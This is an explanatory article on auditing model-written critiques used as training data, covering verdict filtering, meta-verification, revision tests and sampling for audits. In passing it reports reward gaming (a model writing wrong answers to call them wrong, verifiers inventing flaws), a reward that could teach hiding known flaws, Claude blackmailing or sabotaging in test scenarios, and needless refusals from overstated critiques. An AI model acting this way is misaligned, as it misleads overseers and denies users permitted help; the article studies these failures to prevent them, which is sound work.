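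Lai and colleagues accept that one verdict can have several valid reasons, but they consider this mostly a theoretical problem because the strongest models rarely failed their test. That result is some evidence that good judges converge on the same reasons. The evidence is weaker than it looks because a model wrote the references, and models often have the same blind spots.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether agreement with people indicates a correct critique. They labelled 49 critiques as correct or incorrect, then had models predict the labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 45 when it compared the main points of each critique with those of a human one, and on 36 when it had no human critique for reference. GPT-5 mini was right on 42 and 24. Agreement with people therefore seems to be a useful sign of a correct critique, at least for models that are poor at judging critiques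 unaided. But 49 cases are too few to show how often a model is right when it makes a criticism that the human critique doesn't.

### Does verdict filtering improve the student?

Filtering critiques by verdict might not help much if right verdicts so often come with bad reasons. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Length Scaling*, using critiques that compared two answers. With DeepSeek-V3 as the teacher, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters learned to write such critiques and act as a judge. The student scored 70.1% after training on 9,000 critiques with verified verdicts and 69.8% after training on 9,000 unfiltered ones. Zhang and colleagues called the difference negligible and used unfiltered critiques in their main experiments. Elsewhere, the paper reports that training on everything worked better than aggressive filtering. That doesn't match these two scores,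 but either way the filter helped little or not at all.

The teacher's verdicts were 87% to 90% right, so the unfiltered corpus contained only about 900 to 1,200 wrong ones. That many errors probably do little harm to a student, especially if they are scattered. The result is weak evidence about a teacher whose verdicts are wrong 30% or 40% of the time.

It also doesn't show that the truth of the reasons is unimportant, because nobody checked the reasons in either corpus. Suppose 88% of the teacher's verdicts were right, and each verdict was either based on sound reasons or guessed at random. Then 76% of its critiques would have been sound, and filtering would have cut the share of bad ones from 24% to about 14%, so both students would still have trained on many bad reasons. The benchmarks scored only the students' verdicts, so either student could have learned false reasons without scoring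 lower.

Filtering may matter more when more of the material is wrong. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) tested this on a different kind of training data, records of a teacher model carrying out computer tasks. On one set, removing failed attempts cut the data from 35,100 records to 25,400 and barely changed the student's score, from 56.0 to 56.4. On a harder set, where about half of the attempts had failed, removing them raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4. That gain is about as large as the uncertainty reported for each score, so it is only weak support.

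What the filter checks seems to matter more. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) compared two students trained on critiques in which a teacher judged every step of a solution, where the correct label for each step was known. One student trained on 65,000 critiques whose step judgments matched those labels, and the other on 128,000 critiques for which only the final verdict had been checked. The second student was a substantially worse verifier, despite having almost twice as much data. Step labels are harder to match by luck than a single verdict. A teacher that guesses at random on eight steps gets them all right once in 256 attempts, although one that always approves every step will still pass the filter whenever the solution has no mistakes.

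## How can the content of a critique be checked?

Developers can check a critique's reasons, not just its verdict, in four main ways. They can use a second model to check whether the reported flaws exist. They can have a model revise the answer using the critique and see whether the revision is correct. They can compare the critique with one that a person wrote. Or they can collect several assessments and accept a flaw only if it comes with evidence that someone can test. Most of these checks are better at catching reported flaws that don't exist than real flaws that the critique missed.

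The table shows how the checks would treat three faulty critiques of the shirt problem if the checkers made no mistakes. In that problem, the shirt costs 80 after a 20% discount, so its original price was 100.

| Check | False flag: rejects 80 / 0.8 = 100 | Miss: approves 80 × 1.2 = 96 | Unfounded: rejects 96 because "80 × 1.2 is 98" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the verdict with an answer key | caught | caught | passes |
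| Ask whether the reported flaws exist | caught | passes | caught |
| See whether a revision is correct | caught if the reviser follows it | usually caught | often passes |
| Compare with a human critique | caught | caught | caught |
| Demand evidence for each flaw | caught | passes | caught |

### Full reward for invented flaws

DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier lists the problems in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. To train it, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. If the mathematicians' score was *s* and the verifier's was *s*′, the verifier's reward was

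$$R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1-|s'-s|$$

where the format term is 1 if the output contains both an analysis and a score. Nothing in this reward depends on whether the listed problems exist. Given a proof that the mathematicians scored 0, the verifier could invent a gap in the third step, award a 0 and collect the full reward.

The remedy was meta-verification, a second assessment of whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Mathematicians graded the verifier's analyses by these rules:

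- An analysis gets 0 if every flaw it reports is mistaken.
- It gets 0.5 if some of the reported flaws are mistaken and others are real.
- It also gets 0.5 if the flaws are real but the wording is inaccurate or the score doesn't fit them.
- Otherwise it gets 1.

A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these grades by reinforcement learning. Its grade then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

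$$R_V = R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Suppose 80 × 1.2 = 96 were a proof that the mathematicians had scored 0. A critique's reward is the product of two numbers, one for matching the mathematicians' score and one from the meta-verifier. The unfounded critique gives the proof the right score for an imaginary reason, so it earns 1 × 0 = 0. The miss gives the proof a score of 1 and reports no flaws, so it earns 0 × 1 = 0. Only the mathematicians' score penalises the miss, because under the grading rules the meta-verifier must accept any analysis that reports no flaws, even if the proof has obvious errors. A developer who used meta-verification alone, on answers without known scores, would therefore keep every critique that approved a wrong answer and reported no flaws.

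The combined reward doesn't require a complete list of flaws either. If a proof has two fatal errors, an analysis that finds one and awards a 0 earns as much as an analysis that finds both.

### From 0.85 to 0.96

The meta-verifier's average grade for the quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the verifier had been trained to get high grades from the meta-verifier, so some of the rise could come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Mathematicians could settle this by grading analyses from before and after that training without knowing which were which, but the paper reports no such comparison.

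The averages also don't measure precision, because an analysis that reports nothing normally gets a grade of 1. If half of the analyses reported nothing, the average for the other half would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92.

Mathematicians graded the finished system's proofs, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 of its own analyses, and when it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof. So the system seems to overlook few serious flaws in competition proofs when it analyzes each proof 64 times. The grades are weaker evidence of how often it reports flaws that don't exist.

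The model that writes the proofs also learned to assess its own work. It appended an analysis to each proof and earned

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

where *s* is now the verifier's score for the proof, and the other two terms grade the model's own analysis. A wrong proof earns 0.24 if the model correctly identifies its fatal flaw, and nothing if the model calls the proof correct. This encourages honesty as long as the verifier is right. If the verifier overlooks a fatal flaw and awards a 1, a model that reports the flaw and scores itself 0 earns 0.76, while one that reports no problem earns 1. A miss by the teacher can thus train the student to keep quiet about a flaw that it has found.

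### Labelling proofs without experts

As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and the mathematicians needed more time to find them. Shao and colleagues first gave them several of the verifier's analyses to work from, then automated the job:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a flaw *m* times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm its findings.
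3. If at least *k* valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the proof receives a 1. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to a mathematician.

Shao and colleagues report that the resulting labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figure.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the second step matters. Suppose each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a subtle flaw. With 16 analyses, the chance that at least one finds it is 97% (1 − 0.8¹⁶). But if each analysis also has a 10% chance of reporting a nonexistent flaw in a sound proof, 81% of sound proofs will get at least one false flag. Suppose each reported flaw is then put to a majority vote of five assessments, each wrong 20% of the time. If one confirmed flaw is enough to lower the score, the share of sound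 proofs marked down falls from 81% to about 9%, and the chance of catching the real flaw hardly changes.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, all 16 analyses will miss it, and the proof will enter the next round of training labelled as perfect.

### Does the answer improve?

In the revision test, a model uses a critique to revise the answer it criticizes, and the critique passes if the revised answer is correct. The correct answer must be known, but no one has to read the critique.

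Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, built this test into a reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question. They added a second stage, the second-order rollout, in which the model also writes several critiques of an answer. A critique with the right verdict earned 0.7. Because verdicts are easy to guess, the researchers wanted a further signal about the reasons. They proposed revising the answer *n* times with the critique in view and counting the number *k* of correct revisions. The critique then earns an extra 0.7*k*/*n* if it rejected the answer and 0.1*k*/*n* if it approved it. These are the totals when all the revisions are correct or all are wrong:

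| Original answer | Critique's verdict | Reward if revisions are correct | Reward if revisions are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| wrong | correct | 0.1 | 0 |
| right | correct | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| right | wrong | 0.7 | 0 |

The reward strongly favours critiques that lead from a wrong answer to a right one, but it does little to discourage false objections that the reviser ignores. If a critique rejects the correct price of 100 and the reviser keeps 100, the critique receives a reward of 0.7, only 0.1 less than if it had correctly approved the answer.

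The experiments used only one revision per critique to save computing power. Even so, adding the revision reward improved both the answers and the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500. The researchers did not check whether the model's reasons had become more accurate.

A single revision is a very noisy measure of whether a critique is sound. Suppose revisions are correct 80% of the time after a sound critique and 60% of the time after an unfounded one. With one revision each, the sound critique scores higher in only 32% of comparisons, and most of the rest are ties. With 32 revisions each, it scores higher about 95% of the time, but this takes 32 times as much compute.

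A model that writes both the answers and the critiques can also exploit such a reward. When Yang and colleagues trained a model only on critiques of its own fresh answers, rewarding just the verdicts, it apparently learned to write wrong answers and then call them wrong. The revision reward wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the table shows that a critique can earn 1.4 if the answer is wrong but easy to fix, and at most 0.8 if the answer is right. Training the model to answer correctly at the same time encourages it to keep solving the problems, and with this joint training, fresh answers worked better than a fixed set.

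### Revisions that owe nothing to the critique

As the first section noted, a reviser that reads "incorrect" and starts over may well reach 100, even if the critique's only reason is that "80 × 1.2 is 98". The critique then passes the test, and a student trained to write it learns the arithmetic error.

One safeguard would be to measure how often the reviser succeeds when told only that the answer is wrong. Suppose it reaches the correct answer, 100, in six of ten attempts after that hint, in nine after the sound critique and in five after the unfounded one. Compared with the hint alone, the sound critique adds three successes and the unfounded one leads to one fewer, even though the unfounded critique would pass a single revision test half the time.

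Jin and colleagues use a different safeguard when they train a strong model on a weaker model's critiques. A critique enters the training data only if the revised answer is correct and the critique also passes a rubric check for relevance and usefulness as guidance for a revision. They added the rubric because a correct revision might follow a vague or irrelevant critique that didn't contribute to the improvement. But a critique can be relevant and useful without being true. For example, the critique "80 × 1.2 is 98" is false, but it points at the faulty line and prompts a recalculation, so a lenient checker could accept it.

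In the experiment described in the first section, Jin and colleagues used misleading critiques, which had turned a right answer into a wrong one. They also tested critiques that had turned a wrong answer into a right one and critiques chosen at random, again reusing each one with the model's other attempts. In the table, the misleading critiques are labeled "worst" and the helpful ones "best". The table shows the percentage of science questions (GPQA) and instruction tasks (IFEval) solved in at least one of 4 or 16 attempts.

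| Critique | GPQA, 4 attempts | GPQA, 16 attempts | IFEval, 4 attempts | IFEval, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 83.8 | 72.3 | 77.8 |
| Best | 80.3 | 92.4 | 86.0 | 90.9 |
| Random | 72.2 | 87.4 | 83.0 | 88.5 |
| Worst | 68.2 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 88.0 |

The best critiques beat the worst by 9 to 12 points on the science questions (GPQA) and by 3 to 4 points on the instructions, so the revision test picks out critiques that help with other attempts at the same problem. Those critiques aren't necessarily correct. GPQA is multiple-choice, so some of the best critiques may have helped just by naming the right option.

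Training on critiques that passed both checks raised the strong model's average score on IFEval from 61.6% to 68.7% at its peak. On science questions, the average rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. Jin and colleagues did not train a model on unfiltered critiques or on critiques that had passed only one of the checks, so their results can't show what the rubric contributes.

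The clearest evidence for the revision test comes from MultiCritique, the 2024 corpus of merged critiques. For its reinforcement learning data, Lan and colleagues paired a better and a worse critique of the same answer, using GPT-4's list of the faults in each critique. Four small models then revised the answer eight times with each critique. An answer key was used to score the revisions of mathematics answers, and a scoring model rated the rest. A pair stayed in the data only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions on average. Because the same models revised the same answer both times, the comparison largely cancels out what they could have done without a critique.

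GPT-4 rated the resulting student's critiques at 6.07 out of 10, up from 5.71 before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on pairs that hadn't been filtered by the revision test lowered the rating from 5.71 to 4.84. The test required 64 revisions for every pair.

The revision test can catch misses as well as false flags. If a critique approves the wrong answer 96, the reviser will probably keep it, and the critique fails the test. The test is much less informative when the original answer is right, because almost any approval passes, including one that praises the answer for something it doesn't contain.

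### Comparison with human critiques, point by point

Critiques written by people provide a standard that doesn't depend on a reviser. The previous section described a score for how many of people's reasons a model also gives. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to train a model that judges pairs of answers. The data had 60,000 pairs, and people had explained their choice for 12,000 of them. For the other 48,000, only the choice was known.

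A commercial model, Qwen3.7-Max, first extracted the separate points from the human critiques. From these lists, a helper model learned to write one to five points that a good critique of a given pair should make. Another helper then labelled each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. Suppose one point is that the second answer gets a multiplication wrong. A critique that calls this answer "less detailed" misses the point, and one that praises its calculation gets the point wrong. With *m* matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect points, the critique scores

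$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

When three of four points match, the score is 0.86 if the fourth is missing and 0.75 if it is incorrect, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. The judge's reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 + λ*q* for a right one, where *q* is the score and λ sets how much the reasons count.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues calculated the share of the judge's correct verdicts that came with an unreliable critique, meaning one whose main arguments GPT-5.5 rated as agreeing poorly with the human critique. For a judge built on Google's Gemma3-12B, the share was 17.1% with the full method and 25.8% without the reward for reasons. This measure favours the method somewhat, because the training also rewards agreement with human critiques.

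A more independent check is to train other models with the judge and measure how they perform. The researchers used several judges to train copies of a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning. The model's IFEval score was 84.8 before training. It fell to 83.7 with a judge rewarded only for its verdicts and rose to 87.1 with the EnGRICH judge.

Like the score in the previous section, this check ignores false flags unrelated to the listed points and gives no credit for true objections that aren't on the list. It therefore does little to encourage the judge to look for flaws that people overlooked.

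Human critiques are expensive, so the method tries to extend their use to the 48,000 pairs that have none. For those pairs, the first helper is rewarded if its points lead to higher scores for critiques with the right verdict than for critiques with the wrong one. A false point that favours the better answer could also earn this reward. Extending the checks on reasons to these pairs still helped overall. The share of unreliable critiques was 17.1%, compared with 22.1% when Li and colleagues restricted the checks to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. They also tried 3,000 and 6,000 human critiques, and each increase improved the judge.

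### Repeated checks and several models

Developers without human critiques or answer keys can have a model check the same answer many times. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B check 64,000 solutions to mathematics problems 16 times each, or about a million checks in total. Each check marked every step as correct or incorrect, and the researchers accepted the majority verdict on each step. For each solution, they then kept one written check that agreed with the majority on every step.

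The researchers also labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions without seeing the model's labels. The majority vote agreed with them on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Even at 89%, a ten-step solution would have entirely correct labels only 31% of the time if the errors were independent.

The vote also produced better training data. A smaller model trained to write these checks with their reasons scored 65.7 at finding the first wrong step in a solution, compared with 59.8 after training on single checks. It scored only 63.2 after training on single checks that the teacher had made with the correct final answer in view. Rahman and colleagues explain that the teacher relied too much on that answer, approving flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejecting sound steps in solutions that didn't.

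Voting doesn't remove the teacher's systematic errors, and in this method it covers only the marks for each step. The reasons in the check that entered the corpus came from a single attempt. A check that says "this step is wrong because 80 × 1.2 is 98" could therefore be selected because most attempts also marked the step wrong, even though 80 × 1.2 is 96.

Using different models should help with systematic errors, to the extent that the models don't share them. For MultiCritique, Lan and colleagues did not let the four teacher models discuss their critiques, because they had found that models easily influenced one another. Using four teachers and a round of sorting gave a fairly small improvement over the best single teacher, GPT-4. GPT-4 rated a student trained on the merged critiques at 5.17 out of 10, compared with 5.07 for a student trained on GPT-4's critiques alone. The merged critiques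 helped somewhat more with revisions of mathematics and code, where 20.9% of the revised answers were correct, compared with 18.4%.

### Flaws that come with evidence

Some critiques can include evidence that proves the error they claim. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires each critique to include such evidence, called a witness, which a checker can test by looking at only a small part of the answer. A witness might be a counterexample to a claimed theorem, an input that makes a program fail, or two lines that contradict each other. For the shirt, a witness against the answer 96 is that 20% off 96 leaves 76.80, not 80. Anyone with a calculator can confirm this without knowing how to find the original price.

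If the witness is valid, the answer is wrong. The answer may still be wrong even if attempts to produce a witness have failed so far.

Marro and colleagues used this rule to compare models, not to build a training corpus. Eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions and answered one another's, giving 2,464 answers. The model that wrote a question could accept an answer or criticise it, and the two models could then debate the criticism. The other models voted on whether it was valid. A unanimous vote stood, and people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science settled the rest, using any tools they liked. This took about 90 hours, or a little over two minutes per answer on average, far less than reading every answer in full would have taken.

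The final judge could be less capable than the models it judged. When the researchers replaced the people with a single model, the ranking of the models stayed almost the same, with correlations of 0.98 to 1, even when the judge was GPT-3.5, the weakest of the eight. However, a ranking can stay almost the same even if many rulings on individual critiques are wrong, and a critique corpus depends on those rulings being right.

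A corpus would also need a stricter rule than this experiment used. A critique won if it identified at least one real and important error, even if it also raised false ones. A developer who wanted to train a student on every word would first have to require a witness for each reported flaw and delete the flaws without one. That would also delete true criticisms that are hard to prove. Marro and colleagues caution against using their method where correctness is disputed, as in ethics or creative writing. For example, a critic can quote a false promise from an answer but can't prove by quotation that the answer is too blunt.

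### Who checks the checker?

A model that checks critiques also makes mistakes, and so would a third model that checked the second. Each added check uses more computing power and can also reject real flaws. Suppose a teacher reports 100 flaws, of which 80 are real, and a checker accepts 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. That leaves 72 real flaws and 4 false ones, so precision rises from 80% to 95%. A second, independent checker of the same quality would leave about 65 real flaws and 1 false one. Precision would then be almost 99%, but the two checkers would have rejected about 15 real flaws that the teacher had found. A second checker that made the same mistakes as the first would accept the same 76 reported flaws, so precision would stay at 95%.

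The regress of models checking models can stop early, partly because some checks don't end in a model's opinion. A program can run a failing test or compare a number with an answer key, and a person can grade a sample of the last checker's decisions.

The other reason is that confirming a stated flaw is usually easier than finding one. Suppose a model judges any single step of a proof correctly 98% of the time. If it searches a sound 40-step proof for errors, it has a 55% chance of objecting to at least one step (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). If it instead checks another model's critique, which alleges a specific flaw in one step, it only has to judge that step and errs 2% of the time. The same model is therefore much more reliable at checking critiques than at writing them. Shao and colleagues also found that models need fewer examples to learn meta-verification than to learn verification.

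The advantage shrinks when the checker trusts the critique instead of testing it, as some of the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments did. It also shrinks when a flaw isn't in one specific place. For example, to confirm that a proof leaves out a case, a checker may have to work through the whole argument.

When a critique misses a flaw, it gives the checker nothing to confirm, so checking for misses is no easier than looking for flaws without the critique. Searching the answer more times with more varied models will reveal some of the missed flaws, as will comparing it with an answer key where one exists.

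Marro and colleagues estimated how many errors survive all of these checks. They took pairs of answers to the same question that no critic had refuted, and used GPT-5.4 to find pairs in which the answers contradicted each other. Of 3,779 pairs, 160 (about 4%) did, which means at least one wrong answer in each had passed every check. The share was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the strongest models. But this method can't detect a mistake that both answers share, and the strongest models may be the most likely to produce such pairs.

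## How much checking does a critique corpus need before alignment training?

Alignment training shapes a model's values and conduct, such as how honest it is and which requests it refuses. A developer should read at least a few hundred critiques, spread across topics, before using them for alignment training, and should test the student model afterward. The developer can use statistics to choose the sample sizes, but not to decide what error rate is acceptable. Most experiments on acceptable error rates used mathematics or code, where an answer key exists.

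### Critiques without an answer key

Suppose a user asks whether they can take ibuprofen with a glass of wine. The answer says this is usually fine for a healthy adult but not for someone with a stomach ulcer. The teacher writes: "The answer doesn't mention ulcers. This breaks the rule on medical warnings. It should have told the user to see a doctor."

Anyone can see that the claim about ulcers is false. The developer's written rules determine whether the answer broke a rule. Sensible people may disagree about whether it should have sent the user to a doctor, because that depends on how much they value caution. Verdict filtering can't settle that disagreement because there is no answer key, and the revision test can't because someone would first have to decide which answer is better.

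Preference labels can hide a judgment about priorities. In UltraFeedback, a large public dataset, GPT-4 scored and criticised other models' answers. A popular version reduces the scores to a pair of answers per question, with one marked as preferred. *Helpful or Safe?* used other scoring models to judge 500 of these pairs again. Two general-purpose models agreed with the preferred answer 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a model that scored safety agreed only 45.2% of the time. The paper concludes that the labels contain a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Many of the pairs may raise no safety issue, which would also push agreement towards 50%. Either way, a developer who trains on these labels adopts the priorities reflected in GPT-4's scores, and counting false statements would not reveal them.

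Detailed rules can turn some disputes about values into questions of fact. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) used AI to help write long definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. The harassment definition has more than 300 lines and includes rulings on cases such as criticism of a public figure's work. When pairs of models classified real chatbot conversations using one-paragraph definitions, they disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations. With the long definitions, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 of every 1,000.

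People found the long definitions harder to apply. The table shows how often three people, or three models from different companies, did not all agree on whether a conversation showed harmful intent when given the long definitions.

| Category | People, per 1,000 conversations | Models, per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

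Models can agree on a misreading, and everyone can apply a bad rule in the same way. But if the developer hasn't settled the rules before the audit, the number of criticisms marked "false" will depend partly on the readers' tastes.

Two readers should mark each objection as true, false or disputed. Counting disputed objections as false would exaggerate the teacher's error rate. Leaving them out would hide whether the teacher always takes the same side, for example by objecting whenever a medical answer doesn't recommend seeing a doctor. The developer can then decide whether the student should learn that preference.

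### Overstated criticism and needless refusal

Exaggerated critiques could make a student refuse harmless requests. A reviser that accepts the criticism of the ibuprofen answer may replace useful information with advice to see a doctor. A student trained on many such revisions might stop answering medical questions. This is an inference, because the closest experiments trained students on refusals, not on critiques.

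In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), researchers trained three models on harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then resisted over 90% of harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless prompts that looked harmful rose above 20%. The smallest model's probability of refusing one ordinary prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. The researchers explain that training on one prompt also changes the response to any prompt the model represents similarly.

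*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this explanation. The paper extracted the parts of harmful requests that set off refusals, which it calls triggers. Models were more likely to refuse a harmless request when its meaning was closer to a trigger.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates safety answers into a refusal statement, such as "I can't help with that", and a rationale that explains the problem. The refusal statements contributed to needless refusals. Training on the rationales alone reduced needless refusals and rarely made the model less safe. This is mildly encouraging for critiques, which consist mostly of reasons. But an overstated critique gives a bad reason for objecting to a harmless answer, and training on it could teach the student to treat harmless content as dangerous.

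For a direct test, researchers would train two student models on the same questions and answers, one with accurate critiques and one with critiques that exaggerate the harm, then compare how often each refuses harmless requests. Until someone does this, developers should at least measure refusals of harmless requests, such as how to kill a stuck computer process, before and after training.

Developers can also skip the critique when an answer doesn't need one. In *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model first rates its own answer from 1 to 5 on each principle in a written list. It criticises and revises the answer only if any rating falls below 3, partly because unnecessary revision can make a good answer worse. The same rule could keep needless critiques out of a corpus, provided the ratings are reliable.

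### How far does alignment training carry over?

An audit covers the situations in the corpus, but the student will meet others. The evidence on whether alignment training carries over is mixed.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 records of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios lowered the rate only to 15%. When the researchers prompted the model that wrote the records to reason about its values, training on the new records lowered the rate to about 3%.

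Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked even better. Three million tokens of advice reduced misbehaviour about as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of its conduct.

One step in writing this advice resembles using a critique as context. Claude reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and rewrote the response to fit. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases instead of about 1%. A model's review of its own work can therefore greatly affect how a student model behaves, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't vary whether the review was correct.

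They also found that a poorly chosen check can do harm. Using a preference model to select records from the test-like scenarios gave worse results than asking a language model whether the assistant had behaved well. The researchers think the preference model judged conduct poorly in these scenarios. A developer should therefore test an automatic checker on the corpus's topics before using it to select critiques.

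Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios similar to those in the test did little to improve behaviour in other situations.

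Other fixes have generalized further. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The student's earlier training can change what it learns from the same material. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. Reviewers therefore can't fully predict a corpus's effect by reading it, however carefully.

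Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Lindsey tested wrong critiques. If good reasons carry over to new situations, false ones might too. If alignment training often has only narrow effects, a false critique might do harm only in similar situations, but sound critiques might also lose much of their benefit. To find out, developers have to test the student in situations unlike those in the corpus.

### How many critiques to read

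For a random sample, the number of critiques needed to estimate an error rate *p* to within *d* either way is approximately

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Estimating a rate near 20% to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence (*z* = 1.96) takes a sample of 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0009, or about 683 critiques. One reader would need between 57 and 171 hours to check them at 5 to 15 minutes each, the pace of the people who rated short critiques by hand. The sample size hardly depends on the size of the corpus, as long as the corpus is much larger than the sample.

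A developer who hopes to find no errors can read fewer critiques. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors in 300 critiques is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%, so finding none in 300 is good evidence that the rate is below roughly 1%. The Wilson interval gives a slightly more cautious limit of 1.3%. If readers notice only 80% of the errors, the 1% limit rises to about 1.25%.

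Even an error rate below 1% can hide a serious problem. Suppose 1% of a corpus of 50,000 critiques concerns medicines, and in half of those the teacher wrongly insists that the response should have recommended a doctor. The corpus then contains the same false objection 250 times, but its overall error rate is only 0.5%. A random sample of 300 would contain about three critiques on medicines, and there is a 22% chance that it would include none of the faulty ones. If it did include one, readers might easily mistake it for an isolated error.

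Sampling within each topic makes such errors much easier to find. The table shows how many critiques a developer must read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error when all the errors are in a topic that makes up 1% of the corpus.

| Share of the topic's critiques with the error | Sampling only that topic | Sampling the whole corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 598 |
| 20% | 14 | 1,497 |
| 10% | 29 | 2,995 |
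| 5% | 59 | 5,990 |

For a corpus with 20 topics, reading 29 critiques per topic makes 580 in total, fewer than the 683 needed for the overall estimate. A single serious error doesn't establish a pattern, so readers who find one should read another 20 or 30 critiques on that topic.

Equal samples from unequal topics distort the average. Suppose critiques on medicines are wrong 40% of the time and make up 1% of the corpus, while the rest are wrong 5% of the time. Reading equal numbers from the two groups would suggest an error rate of 22.5%. Weighting each group by its share of the corpus gives the true rate:

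$$0.01 \times 40\% + 0.99 \times 5\% = 5.35\%$$

Berlin and Swanda used this kind of correction. Because harmful conversations are rare, they oversampled conversations that an automatic system had flagged, then reweighted the results to match normal traffic.

### Topics, sources and shortcuts

It is useful to divide a corpus by the source of its questions as well as by topic. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained a model on different parts of UltraFeedback and found that the source of the questions mattered more than the strength of the models that had answered them. The model's safety score was 91.8 before this training. It fell to 87.5 after training on about 20,000 examples with questions from ShareGPT, but only to 91.3 after training on a similar number with questions from Flan V2. An audit should therefore sample each source of questions separately.

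Errors can also cluster by the model that wrote the responses, so the average error rate alone may not show which results to distrust. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of whether safety training suppresses cultural knowledge, used a small model to judge which responses were refusals. Three people reviewed 500 responses that it had labelled as refusals and found that 27.2% contained a real answer. The mistakes mattered mainly for one model, FANAR-1.9B, which often gave long, hedged replies. Correcting the labels reduced the apparent loss of knowledge from 20.5% to 1.9% in that model and from 27.3% to 11.6% in another, Aya-Expanse-8B.

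Some harmful patterns involve no errors. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined the training data for guard models, which screen conversations for harmful content. In one dataset of 21,286 responses to harmful requests, all 10,651 refusals were labeled "unharmful". Each label may well be right, but together they let a guard learn that any response containing a refusal is safe. One guard scored 37.7% on a measure of sensitivity to refusal wording, compared with 0.7% in a control test.

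A developer could find these shortcuts without reading the critiques by counting how often each verdict occurs with each topic, answer length and common phrase. For example, if every answer that recommends seeing a doctor gets a good verdict, the student may learn to give that advice instead of judging the risk.

### The scoring error in UltraFeedback

Argilla, a company that makes software for reviewing data, found an error in UltraFeedback while developing *Notus*, a chat model released in December 2023. Others had already begun training on the dataset. Argilla sorted the examples by score and noticed that some of the highest-scoring answers seemed poor. When the team displayed GPT-4's critiques next to the scores, it found very negative critiques of answers that had mostly received a 10, the highest possible score. It identified hundreds of cases at first and later traced the problem to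 about 2,000. Argilla reported the error to the dataset's developers and to the team behind Zephyr, another chat model, whose training data had the same mismatch.

Argilla then chose the preferred answers by averaging the separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, ignoring the faulty overall score. Notus beat Zephyr on two benchmarks and roughly matched it on a third. The comparison doesn't show how much harm the error did, because the new rule changed the preferred answer in about half of all cases. UltraFeedback has roughly 60,000 questions, so 2,000 faulty examples can't account for most of that change.

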